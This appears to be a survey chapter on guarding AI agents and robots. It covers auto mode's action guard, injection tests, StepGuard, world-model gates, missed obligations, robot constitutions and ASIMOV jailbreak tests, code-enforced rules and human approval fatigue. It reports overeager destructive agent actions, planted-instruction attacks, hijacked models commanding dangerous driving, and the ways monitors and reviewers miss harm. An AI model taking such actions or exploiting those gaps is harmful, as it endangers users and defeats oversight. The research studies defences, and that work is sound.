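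Other changes give the guard facts without exposing it to tool output. If a command could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself first checks for any and tells the guard what it found. It also checks whether an upload's destination is public or private, because an upload that is routine to a private destination can be a leak to a public one.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the guard before and after these improvements by inserting attacks into real coding sessions. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved guard caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The attacks were deliberately malicious, so these rates can't be compared with the 17% for overeager actions.

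The rules Anthropic reported in November 2026 are much longer and more specific than the March list. For instance, the guard blocks a command that deletes an entire folder if the folder's name is given as a variable whose value the guard can't determine. The agent can repeat the command with the full name written out, so that the guard can check what would be deleted.

Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the guard blocks uploads until that person lifts the ban, even if the agent believes the reason for it has passed. But the guard rereads the conversation each time, so the limit can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a rule enforced by program code for a firm guarantee.

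A few rules have loosened. In March, the block list included uploading directly to a project's main branch, which is now normally allowed. A run without a person present no longer ends after three or twenty blocks. The blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working and can keep trying.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test with 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is a good result for the whole system but weak evidence that the guard works, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average even without it.

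Sharma and colleagues avoid this problem by putting calls to a guard directly, whether or not an agent would ever propose them. They take tasks with a known solution and ask the guard about calls that the task does not need:

leakage = (total weight of unneeded calls allowed) ÷ (total weight of unneeded calls offered)

The weight is 1 for a harmless read and rises to 27 for an irreversible action that involves money or other people. In the rent example, a guard that allows an unnecessary balance check but blocks the redirected payment has a leakage of 1 ÷ (1 + 27), or about 4%. A guard that does the opposite has a leakage of 96%. Among five tested defences, including auto mode, two had almost equal leakage, but the agent's task completion rate differed by 37 percentage points between them. The agent finished more tasks under the one with less leakage, so reducing leakage does not have to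 reduce task completion.

### Judging a step or a whole trajectory

Auto mode judges actions one at a time, before they run. Other guards review a complete trajectory, so they have more evidence but can't prevent any of the actions. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to do both kinds of review. Unlike auto mode's guard, it also reads the results of earlier actions.

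The researchers used synthetic examples for most of the contrast between safe and unsafe behaviour. A language model wrote a trajectory with one planned unsafe step. The researchers kept everything before that step and generated two safe continuations, one where the agent refuses and one where it finds a safer way to proceed. They also generated a harmless task that used the same tools. From such examples, a guard can learn that a robot may move a walking frame when its owner asks for it, but not to lock it away.

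After the first round of training, the guard was too strict. It judged 91.1% of unsafe cases correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. Further training gave more weight to whichever group the guard was currently judging worse, which brought its accuracy to 86.4% on unsafe cases and 78.4% on safe ones.

The researchers compared StepGuard with TS-Guard, which judges single steps, and AgentDoG, which specialises in whole trajectories. They also included OpenAI's general model GPT-5.4 and the text filters Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and ProGuard. The table gives F1 scores in per cent, and the trajectory column shows the average across three benchmarks.

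| Guard | Whole trajectories | Steps, planted instructions | Steps, openly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepGuard | 83.3 | 93.0 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4 | 90.3 | 76.4 |
| TS-Guard | 58.4 | 83.5 | 76.4 |
| AgentDoG | 77.8 | 55.6 | 66.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 15.7 | 26.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 19.1 | 0.0 | 77.3 |
| ProGuard | 33.1 | 9.6 | 82.4 |

Training raised AgentDoG's score for judging trajectories from its base model's 63.3% to 77.8%, but lowered its average score for judging single steps from 69.2% to 61.1%.

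The text filters were nearly useless when an attacker had planted instructions in the agent's material. Qwen3Guard caught none of the unsafe steps, though it still judged about 71% of all steps correctly because most were safe. But all three filters beat StepGuard on openly harmful requests, where the wording reveals the harm. Adding 1,000 openly harmful examples to StepGuard's training raised its score on such requests by 7.8 points and lowered its score on planted instructions by only 0.2 points, so an action guard can also learn to detect open harm.

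StepGuard cut the success rate of attacks on a working agent from 25.1% to 1.2% in one test environment without reducing the number of tasks completed. In a less predictable environment, the attack success rate fell from 21.2% to 9.3%, and task completion fell from 73.3% to 66.7%. Task completion dropped most in the test where users made openly harmful requests. The score for harmful behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%. Each check took about 0.6 seconds, which would be tolerable in a task such as a robot putting away dishes.

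A guard that reads the agent's earlier steps can detect harm that no single action reveals. If the robot has already picked up the walking frame and opened the closet, the guard can detect that turning the key would lock the frame away. It can't observe what happens afterwards, such as the resident getting up at night and finding the frame gone.

### Guards that predict consequences

Some researchers try to supply this foresight with a world model, here a language model that predicts what an action will lead to. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested whether it works. They ran four agent models in simulated office work and household tasks, under three conditions:

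- The agent received no predictions.
- The agent could ask for a prediction and was free to ignore it.
- A gate used predictions to pass or block every eligible action, and the agent had to revise anything it blocked.

The table compares the gate with no predictions. The safety and completion scores for office work run from 0 to 100. The last column gives the percentage of household-task runs that the benchmark could confirm as both successful and safe.

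| Agent model | Office safety | Office completion | Household tasks done safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

On office tasks, the gate made all four agents safer, though two of them completed noticeably less work. On household tasks, only Gemini improved, and the other three did slightly or clearly worse. The gate also multiplied token use by about 6.3 on office tasks and 3.2 on household tasks.

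Predictions helped less when they were optional. In the office setting, two of the four agents became less safe when they could request predictions. The agents usually changed their action after consulting the world model, but the change made the action safer in at most 20% of cases. GPT-5.6-Terra never requested a prediction in the household setting.

Part of the problem is that the world models often missed risky steps even when their overall accuracy was high. Most also became less reliable when predicting more than one step ahead, where foresight would be most useful.

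The researchers also replaced the predictions with faulty ones. When irrelevant text replaced the explanation, Qwen3.5-27B scored 3.5 points higher on office safety than with real predictions, but its completion score fell by 10.5 points. When they fully inverted the predictions, safety reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. An agent that is repeatedly blocked does less and so breaks fewer rules. Some of the apparent benefit of prediction may therefore come from blocking the agent rather than from predicting what its actions would do.

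### Required actions left undone

Every guard described so far checks for actions that the agent should not take, but an agent can also cause harm by failing to act. For example, a robot may reasonably move a resident's walking frame to mop under it. If the robot doesn't put the frame back, the resident is stranded, even if a guard correctly approved every movement.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, use the term "obligations" for safety-critical actions that an agent fails to take. In one of their cases, an agent added a "Remember me" option to the login page of a backup program. The option worked, but the agent never made the server reject expired logins, so a login could still be used long after it expired.

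A model labeled the cause of each security failure in coding runs whose results worked as intended. The agent model GLM-5.3 left an obligation unfulfilled in 56.92% of such runs and took a forbidden action in 30.00%. Some runs had both problems, and 80.77% were unsafe overall. If every unsafe run had at least one of these problems, a guard that caught every forbidden action would still have missed the 50.77% of runs whose only fault was an omission.

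To measure whether models notice omissions, the researchers built a test of 240 real trajectories, which two experienced engineers checked. Half had one to five unfulfilled obligations, and half had none. The best of 14 existing models, Claude Opus 4.8, found 48.97% of these obligations. No model listed all of a trajectory's obligations without error in more than 10% of cases. The three existing guard models found at most 5.60%, and Llama Guard 3 found none.

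Obligations were harder to find if they arose early. Five of the stronger models found an average of 42.8% of the obligations when at most four actions followed the earliest one, and 25.5% when more than sixteen did. For example, they would tend to miss an obligation that arises when a robot moves the frame at the start of a long cleaning job.

The researchers then trained a guard, ObligationGuard, on 40,000 artificial examples. It found 57.52% of the obligations and raised false alarms on about 11% of the trajectories that had none. One model, GPT-5.6-Sol, generated the training examples, drafted the test's answer key and judged whether answers matched it. Using the same model for all three may have favoured ObligationGuard.

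A trial with a working agent avoids that concern because it used ordinary software tests to measure the outcome. When the agent first tried to finish, it received the guard's list of missing actions and could continue working. With this feedback, it completed 15.1% of 186 tasks both correctly and securely, up from 6.5%. A simple reminder to look for safety problems raised the share only to 8.1%. The share of tasks with working code barely changed.

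A guard that runs only when the agent proposes an action cannot catch omissions, because an omission produces no tool call to check. To catch them, the designer has to add a check that runs when the agent reports that it has finished.

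## Written rules, from robot constitutions to program code

A developer can also write down in advance what an agent may and may not do, either as a constitution or as symbolic guardrails. A constitution is a set of rules in ordinary language that a model reads and applies to each case. A symbolic guardrail is a rule that program code or formal logic enforces, with no model judging each case. Auto mode's block rules work like a constitution, because a model decides whether a command matches them.

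A language model can apply the rule "Do not throw away other people's things" to a letter, a sandwich or a borrowed umbrella, but it may give a different verdict if asked twice. Code can't apply the rule until someone defines "throw away" and lists who owns what, but it then always gives the same verdict for the same input.

### Generating a constitution from pictures

Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround* (1942) gave robots three laws: do not harm humans, obey them, and protect yourself, in that order of priority. For decades nobody could build the laws into a robot, because they were in English and not in code. With a language model, a developer only has to put the text at the start of the prompt. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, studied what the text should contain. Working at Google DeepMind, they had models write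 the rules from everyday scenes:

1. The researchers took an ordinary frame from videos of homes and offices, filmed by robots or by people wearing cameras.
2. Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator produced the new picture.
3. Gemini invented several jobs the robot might be doing there, with desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions for each.
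4. In the same step, it wrote rules that would exclude the undesirable instructions.

A picture of a chainsaw on a table, for example, led to a rule against pointing a running chainsaw at any living being. The invented jobs matter because a demolition robot may have a good reason to pick up the chainsaw, while a robot butler clearing the table does not.

The same method can turn reports of real injuries into rules, but the researchers used the injury reports for test questions. All the rules in the robot constitutions they tested came from pictures.

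Thousands of generated rules overlap a great deal. In a process called auto-merge, a model goes through the list and adds a rule to the constitution only if the rule is not already covered and creates no ethical conflict.

### Automatic amendment

A rule that sounds right can fail in a situation its author never considered. A robot surgeon that strictly followed Asimov's first law might refuse to perform a life-saving operation because it would have to cut the patient. Sermanet and colleagues had a model invent a situation where a rule fails, write an amendment to handle it, and repeat this until it found no more problems or reached a set number of rounds. For the first law, this produced an amendment about minimising harm.

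They measured the effect with their ASIMOV benchmark, which has three parts:

- pictures with instructions, including some, such as "Place finger under this", that a model can judge only by looking at the picture
- written scenes based on injury reports from US hospitals, such as a school custodian leaving a freshly mopped hallway without warning signs
- ethical dilemmas, many of them from science fiction

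The whole collection has nearly three million instructions, but most are training material without human labels. The test portion has 2,273 instructions and 1,140 human labels for whether an instruction is undesirable. The score is:

alignment = (verdicts that match the human label) ÷ (all verdicts compared with a label)

Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the instructions in two modes. In the hostile mode, which imitates a model corrupted by an attacker, it was prompted to treat good as bad and bad as good while still strictly following any constitution it had. The table gives alignment in per cent.

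| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Hostile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6 | 33.6 | 58.6 |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1 | 65.1 | 75.1 |
| Asimov's laws, 10 rounds of amendment | 1,101 | 81.5 | 54.0 | 67.7 |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1 | 58.4 | 68.7 |
| 32 generated rules, 5 rounds | 33,776 | 86.7 | 74.6 | 80.6 |
| 128 generated rules, 10 rounds | 297,982 | 87.7 | 80.9 | 84.3 |

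The rise from 68.7% to 80.6% is an average over the two modes, and about two-thirds of it comes from the hostile mode. In normal mode, the 32 rules scored lower than no constitution until the researchers amended them, and only about three points higher afterwards. Even that comparison favours the constitution, because the model without one was asked the vaguer question of whether the instruction was undesirable, rather than whether it broke a rule. A three-word constitution, "Do no harm", scored 86.3% in normal mode. Most of a well-behaved model's score therefore seems to come from its own judgement.

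The benefit is much clearer when a hostile prompt has corrupted the model's judgement. The model can apply a rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" without judging what is good or bad, so the prompt has less to distort. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) also reports that constitutions and further training reduced the damage from such a prompt.

Amending rules can also backfire, as it did with Asimov's laws, and it makes the text much longer. The best constitution is about as long as a short novel, which slows down every check and makes it unlikely that anyone will read all of it. It was the best of 339 that the researchers compared on the same questions, so its score is probably partly due to luck.

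In a separate test, a second model used a constitution to check commands from a model that an attacker had already taken over. The seven commands told a self-driving car to do something dangerous, such as drive into a pedestrian or off a bridge. With some constitutions, the checking model caught all seven. It also caught all seven without a constitution when its prompt asked it to reason first and reminded it that the situation was real. Much of the protection may therefore come from having a second model check the command. Because all seven commands were dangerous, the test could not measure false positives.

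In a live video demonstration, the model correctly objected to using a knife on a hand that lay on the chopping board. But it also wrongly objected to cutting a banana, because its constitution contained a rule about fragile items.

### Later ASIMOV tests

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which tests newer models on harder questions. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 pictures that are each paired with a physical limit. For instance, a robot might be told that it can lift 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with two, and that it must point only to objects it can lift.

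GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the type of danger in written scenes 92.3% of the time on average, but the best accuracy at judging how an action would affect the danger was only 74%. The tested models broke written rules about physical limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Weight is hard to judge from a picture, so some of these errors probably come from poor perception rather than ignoring the rule, though the result for the robot's owner is the same. Extra training in reasoning about such limits gave the researchers' own models lower violation rates than all the others.

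These models date from 2025. Google DeepMind has since released Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a robot's steps and calls other models to carry out the movements. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model follows safety instructions better than its predecessor and other leading models. It also stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near, and resumed only when the area was clear.

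*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a further test, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe tool calls, recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when unsure. This is closer to what an agent does than labelling pictures. But as *ARC* (2026) points out, passing the test does not establish what a specific robot is permitted to do at a specific site. A robot could do well on it and still lack the information that a walking frame is off limits in a particular flat.

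In November 2026, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open-source test of whether robots resist unsafe requests disguised as routine tasks. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), the company also reported 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 82% for ER 2, but did not identify the 99.5% as a score on the new test. If 99.5% resistance means that one attempt in 200 succeeds, and attempts are independent, an attacker who tried 200 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

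### Rules in program code

Some organisations can't accept even a small chance of certain mistakes, such as leaking a patient database. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined how far ordinary program code could rule out such mistakes.

The researchers first reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents that use tools. In 49 of them, the agent received no safety rules, and 19 gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Only five had checkable rules that applied across tasks, and all five were for agents with a narrow job. The researchers chose two of these, one for an airline customer-service agent and one for a car's voice assistant. They also had language models write a set of rules for a medical-records assistant.

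Together, the three sets contained 126 requirements that an agent could follow or break. Code could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. The share was 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for medical records. All but five of the 93 needed only simple measures:

- comparing a tool call with stored data, for example to see whether a ticket belongs to the customer
- rejecting output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the user
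- showing the user a fixed confirmation question, so that the model does not decide whether the user agreed
- replacing the model's summary of an action with a prepared message

The requirements that code could not enforce mostly concerned tone, invented facts, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. One airline rule forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. Code could block the compensation tool until the customer types the exact word "compensation", but this would also deny compensation to a customer who typed "I want my money back".

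The 74% figure doesn't indicate what code could do in a household robot. The researchers excluded robots from their search, and a household robot's work is much more varied than an airline agent's.

They then put the rules into the tools. The original tool for cancelling a ticket needed only the ticket's number. The wrapped version also requires the customer's ID, and cancels only if that ID matches the ticket's owner. Otherwise it returns an error message naming the rule the call broke. The table shows the results. In every case, the agent also had the rules in its prompt.

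| Test | Agent model | Tasks with a violation, unwrapped | Success, unwrapped | Success, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Without the wrapping, the medical agent broke a rule in 62% of tasks when simulated users tried to make it do so. With the wrapping, violations necessarily fell to zero everywhere, because the researchers counted only violations of rules that their code enforces, and the code rejects every call that breaks one.

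Task success rose in all four comparisons, although many people expect strict rules to get in an agent's way. The increases were statistically significant for the car assistant and for medical records, but the two airline increases could be due to chance, since that test has only 50 tasks. An agent that receives a clear error message can correct its mistake and carry on, whereas without the wrapping it may finish with the wrong result.

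The guarantee also depends on the code receiving correct inputs. In the ticket example, the agent fills in the customer's ID itself, so it would pass the check if it entered the ticket owner's ID for a stranger. Taking the ID from the customer's login would prevent this.

### One rule for the kitchen robot

Suppose the developer of the kitchen robot writes this rule: never move an object tagged as a mobility aid without its owner's consent. In code, with x for the object, it could be:

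block move(x) if mobility_aid(x) and not consent(owner(x), x, now)

The line is easy to write, but it needs a good deal of information:

- The camera has to recognise the walking frame, even when somebody has folded it or hung a coat over it.
- Somebody has to have tagged it as a mobility aid. An umbrella that a resident uses as a walking stick will probably have no tag.
- The robot needs a record of who owns it.
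- It needs a record of who agreed to the move, for which object and until when. It also has to recognise who is speaking, because a flatmate saying "she won't mind" is not the owner's consent.
- Every way of moving the frame has to pass through the check, including pushing it aside with a broom.

The last requirement is easy to overlook. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which a software agent's decision can take effect. By its analysis, five of these bypass every kind of control except one in the core of the operating system. A developer could also put a check at a robot's motors, so that every movement must pass it.

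If d is the probability that the robot recognises the frame, g is the share of movements that pass through the check, and the two are independent, then:

miss rate = 1 − d × g

With d = 0.95 and g = 0.98, the robot would miss about 7% of forbidden moves even though the code contains no mistake. A cautious developer could block any object the robot fails to identify, but the robot would then leave many brooms on the floor. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that an unsure robot look from a better angle, test the object carefully or ask.

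When everything works, the rule stops answer (c), the walking frame, and lets the robot put away the mug. It doesn't cover the flatmate's letter, which needs a separate rule. It does help with stored procedures that no longer serve their purpose, because the owner's consent to keep the frame in the closet can expire when she comes home from hospital.

A constitution could cover much more with one sentence, such as "Do not move things that a resident relies on to get around". A model might apply this to the umbrella, or to a stool that a blind resident uses to find the sink. But it might also treat a folded walking frame in the corner as unused.

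It makes sense to use code where a mistake would be serious and the data exist, and a constitution for the rest. Hong and colleagues recommend much the same division. The constitution should be able to add a block but never lift one the code has imposed. If the code misses 7% of forbidden moves and the model applying the constitution misses 20% of those, the robot would make only 1.4% of all forbidden moves. The real figure would probably be higher, because if the frame is misidentified as a clothes rack in the camera data, both checks receive the same wrong information.

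### Models that translate rules into checks

Writing code for every rule is slow, so several systems have a language model help. *GuardAgent* (2024) describes one that adds a guardrail to an existing agent. The developer states a safety request in ordinary language, and a language model uses stored examples of earlier cases to turn the request into a plan and program code. The code checks the agent's input and output and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for a violation. The system needs no extra training, and it gives a verdict only if the code runs successfully.

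Code can run without errors and still check the wrong thing. Given the request "Never take away anything a resident needs for walking", the model might write a check that covers only wheelchairs, crutches and canes. That check would let the robot lock away a walking frame.

According to Toyoda and colleagues, ShieldAgent extracts verifiable rules from existing policy documents and evaluates an agent's sequence of actions against them. From the house rules of a shared flat, it might extract "Post stays on the hall table until its owner collects it". "Be considerate" would be much harder to turn into a verifiable rule.

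Hong and colleagues argue that neither system can guarantee anything, because GuardAgent depends on a model to write the check and ShieldAgent depends on one to find and apply the right rule. The objection is fair but less serious if a person reviews the code once and the agent keeps using that version. If a model writes new code for each request, nobody has time to review it.

RoboGuard turns rules into temporal-logic constraints on a robot's plans. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order and time, in which G means "always" and F means "eventually". It can state that the robot must have consent whenever it moves the frame, and also that it must put the frame back:

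G(move(frame) → consent)

G(move(frame) → F returned(frame))

The second formula could catch an omission that action guards tend to miss, where the robot moves the frame so it can mop and then leaves it out of reach. But "eventually" sets no deadline, so the robot can't break the rule while it is still running. The developer would have to add a deadline, such as five minutes.

Researchers also use such formulas to check robots' past actions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a study in which 38–56% of successful runs in a simulated kitchen broke at least one safety condition. For example, a robot can put a pot on the right burner but knock something over on the way.

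Stopping a robot at that moment also has drawbacks. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) argues that existing monitors of this kind stop obvious hazards but abandon the task, and that they struggle when a harmless task becomes dangerous halfway through. The error message helped the airline and medical agents find another way, but a robot holding a pan of hot oil has fewer options.

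### When rules conflict

In *Runaround*, a robot has orders to fetch a chemical from a dangerous place. It approaches to follow the order but retreats from the danger, so it runs in circles. It stops circling only when a human walks into danger and the first law overrides the conflict.

Generated constitutions can contain similar conflicts. One published by Sermanet and colleagues tells the robot to keep its workspace safe and organised, but also to obtain consent before performing any action. With the walking frame on the kitchen floor, the robot should move it under the first rule but has to ask before doing so under the second. Which rule the model follows may vary from one time to the next. Auto-merge is supposed to keep conflicting rules out, but the researchers found that amended rules tend to become general and resemble each other, and they left a proper search for conflicts to future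 work.

Amending a rule can also create a loophole. Suppose the frame is blocking the only way out during a fire and its owner is unconscious. The consent rule would forbid the robot to move it, so a model might add "unless moving it prevents an injury". This exception is sensible in a fire, but because people can trip over a frame on the kitchen floor, it could also allow the robot to lock the frame in the closet on an ordinary day.

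With code, the developer has to set the order of priority in advance. For instance, the rule could allow an exception only when the smoke alarm is sounding, and only for a move to the nearest clear spot. Anyone can read and test this exception, but it doesn't cover a flood, which a constitution might handle better. Rare emergencies like these are hard to deal with without some judgement from a model or a person.

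### Whose rules

Every set of rules reflects somebody's values, including rules in code. Hong and colleagues count anything meant to prevent a harm as a safety and security requirement, so their study includes the airline's ban on offering compensation. That ban prevents a loss to the airline, and a passenger might well have written the opposite rule.

Sermanet and colleagues do not propose one constitution for all robots. A factory may want its robots to stop whenever a person comes near, while a hospital needs robots that work beside people. One generated rule told the robot to avoid touching door handles without adult supervision, which would be a nuisance in most homes but might suit a healthcare facility. In the video demonstration, the model refused to cut an egg because it classified the egg as a living thing. Most cooks would call that a mistake, but some people think it is wrong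 to use animals for food.

They propose letting people edit the text and basing it on votes from those who will live or work with the robot. They did not collect such votes from different regions and groups, and expect each organisation to collect its own. The benchmarks cannot replace these votes. Jindal and colleagues, for example, dropped written scenarios on which their five raters disagreed too much. This makes the scores more reliable but also removes many of the cases where people's values differ.

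A vote can also go wrong. If four people share the flat and one uses a walking frame, the other three could vote to keep the floor clear. The rule about the owner's consent protects that resident from being outvoted. By including it, the developer takes a side in an ethical disagreement, and should probably ask people who use mobility aids before deciding its wording.

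## Human review

The rule about the walking frame depends on its owner's consent, which neither a model nor a program can give for her, so somebody has to ask her. A human reviewer can bring in information that no other check has, but people get tired, and a reviewer who then approves everything adds very little.

### What a person can add

A person can supply four things that the other checks may lack:

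- preferences, such as whether this household keeps old newspapers
- consent, if the person who answers is the one the action affects
- local knowledge, such as the fact that someone uses the folded frame by the fridge every day
- responsibility, because a person can explain a decision and answer for its results

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that some of the information needed to judge an agent's action is missing from the user's request, so even a perfect model couldn't work it out. "Fix this bug", for example, doesn't specify how far the agent may go. They also point to industry practice, where 15 of the 21 agent products they analysed as of April 2026 asked users to approve individual operations, and none relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. The point about industry practice soon became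 outdated, since Anthropic made its auto mode guard the default in Claude Code in August 2026.

A user who approves an unreadable command may be blamed for harm they had no real chance to prevent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes oversight, which can stop an action, from governance, which holds an organisation responsible for it.

Careful people also disagree. For *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by risk. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52:

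κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The reviewers' level of agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. Two careful residents might easily disagree about the same stool.

### Four review designs

Designers can bring a person in at different times, and the timing determines what the person can still prevent.

| Design | When the person decides | Can the person prevent the harm? |
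|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Just before every action | Yes, if the prompt reveals it |
| Approving a plan | Before the work starts | Yes, if the plan reveals it and the agent keeps to the plan |
| Reviewing escalated cases | When another check objects or is unsure | Yes, but only in cases that the other check passes on |
| Reviewing afterwards | When the work is finished | No, but the person may be able to repair it or stop a repeat |

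Suppose the kitchen robot is about to lock away the walking frame. If it asks about each action, the user sees three routine questions about gripping a frame, opening a closet and turning a key. If the user reviews the whole plan instead, "Put the walking frame in the closet and lock it" is much easier to reject, but the user would not see the problem if the plan were worded only as "Clear the floor". With escalation, the user hears about the frame only if a guard flags the action. With review afterwards, the owner discovers that the frame is missing when she needs it.

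Reviewing an action afterwards works best when the user can undo it. Most edits to program code are easy to reverse, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that some agent actions may be impossible to roll back. The reviewer also has to notice the mistake, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably do this by reviewing an agent's outputs alone. For example, if an agent clears a kitchen floor in an unsafe way, a reviewer who sees only the clear floor may think it succeeded.

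In practice, people combine these designs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. To save effort, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

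In the real coding sessions that *SWE-chat* (2026) analyses, users interrupted the agent in 3.5–5.2% of turns but pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, once the agent had finished. Many of these corrections probably had nothing to do with safety, but a user who relies on correcting the agent afterwards will often be too late to stop an irreversible action.

Experienced users seem to move from approving each action towards watching the agent work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions, while interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of turns. Watching can prevent harm if the user interrupts in time, but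 an agent can delete a folder before most people have read the command.

### The August 2026 study

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person is asked to approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic measured it before making auto mode the default. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a special test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

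Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, so readers can calculate how many commands both stopped and how many neither did.

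| | Guard blocked | Guard allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

At the level of attention they gave, the testers were not much use as a backup to the guard. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the guard alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the guard's blocking rate stayed flat.

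In Anthropic's usage data, users approved 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from the 93% that the company reported in March. But they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. About 62% of users had avoided prompts by either bypassing permissions or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

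A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. The rejected plans are also hard to interpret, because a user may reject a safe plan after thinking of a better one. The planted commands are stronger evidence, since approving them was clearly a mistake.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on both the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was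 also higher with manual approval at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

### Average users and careful experts

The main concern with the tester study is how far its result applies to other people and other work. Chance is a lesser concern because, with 1,053 people, the 95% margin of error on the 13.6% is about two percentage points.

Anthropic sells the product and benefits when customers let agents run longer. The numbers may still be correct, but the company chose the comparison, which covers how each side handled dangerous commands but not how many harmless ones each side blocked in the same sessions.

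The testers were also not working on their own projects, and someone whose own database is at risk would probably read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The test also gave people little chance to use what they know best, which is their own intent. The planted commands were clearly dangerous to anyone who read them, so the study mainly measured attention. In many real cases, the danger depends on what the user meant by an instruction such as "clean up old branches". Auto mode missed 17% of such overeager actions in March, and the user who gave the instruction might have recognised some of them at once.

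Fatigue probably explains the decline over a session, since people also pay less attention to other security warnings that they see repeatedly. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The flagged sessions are weaker evidence because they were not randomly assigned to manual approval or auto mode. Users may prefer to approve actions themselves when they work on live systems, where mistakes would be more serious. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions get flagged. If each mode had 24 sessions with serious harm, but the safety systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%.

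The study is good evidence that routine approval by typical users gives weak protection. It doesn't show that a guard is better than an expert who reads every command. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### Independent studies of approval

Developers describe similar habits themselves. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. Most said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. These answers are self-reported, so some of those who said they read carefully may be less careful than they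 think.

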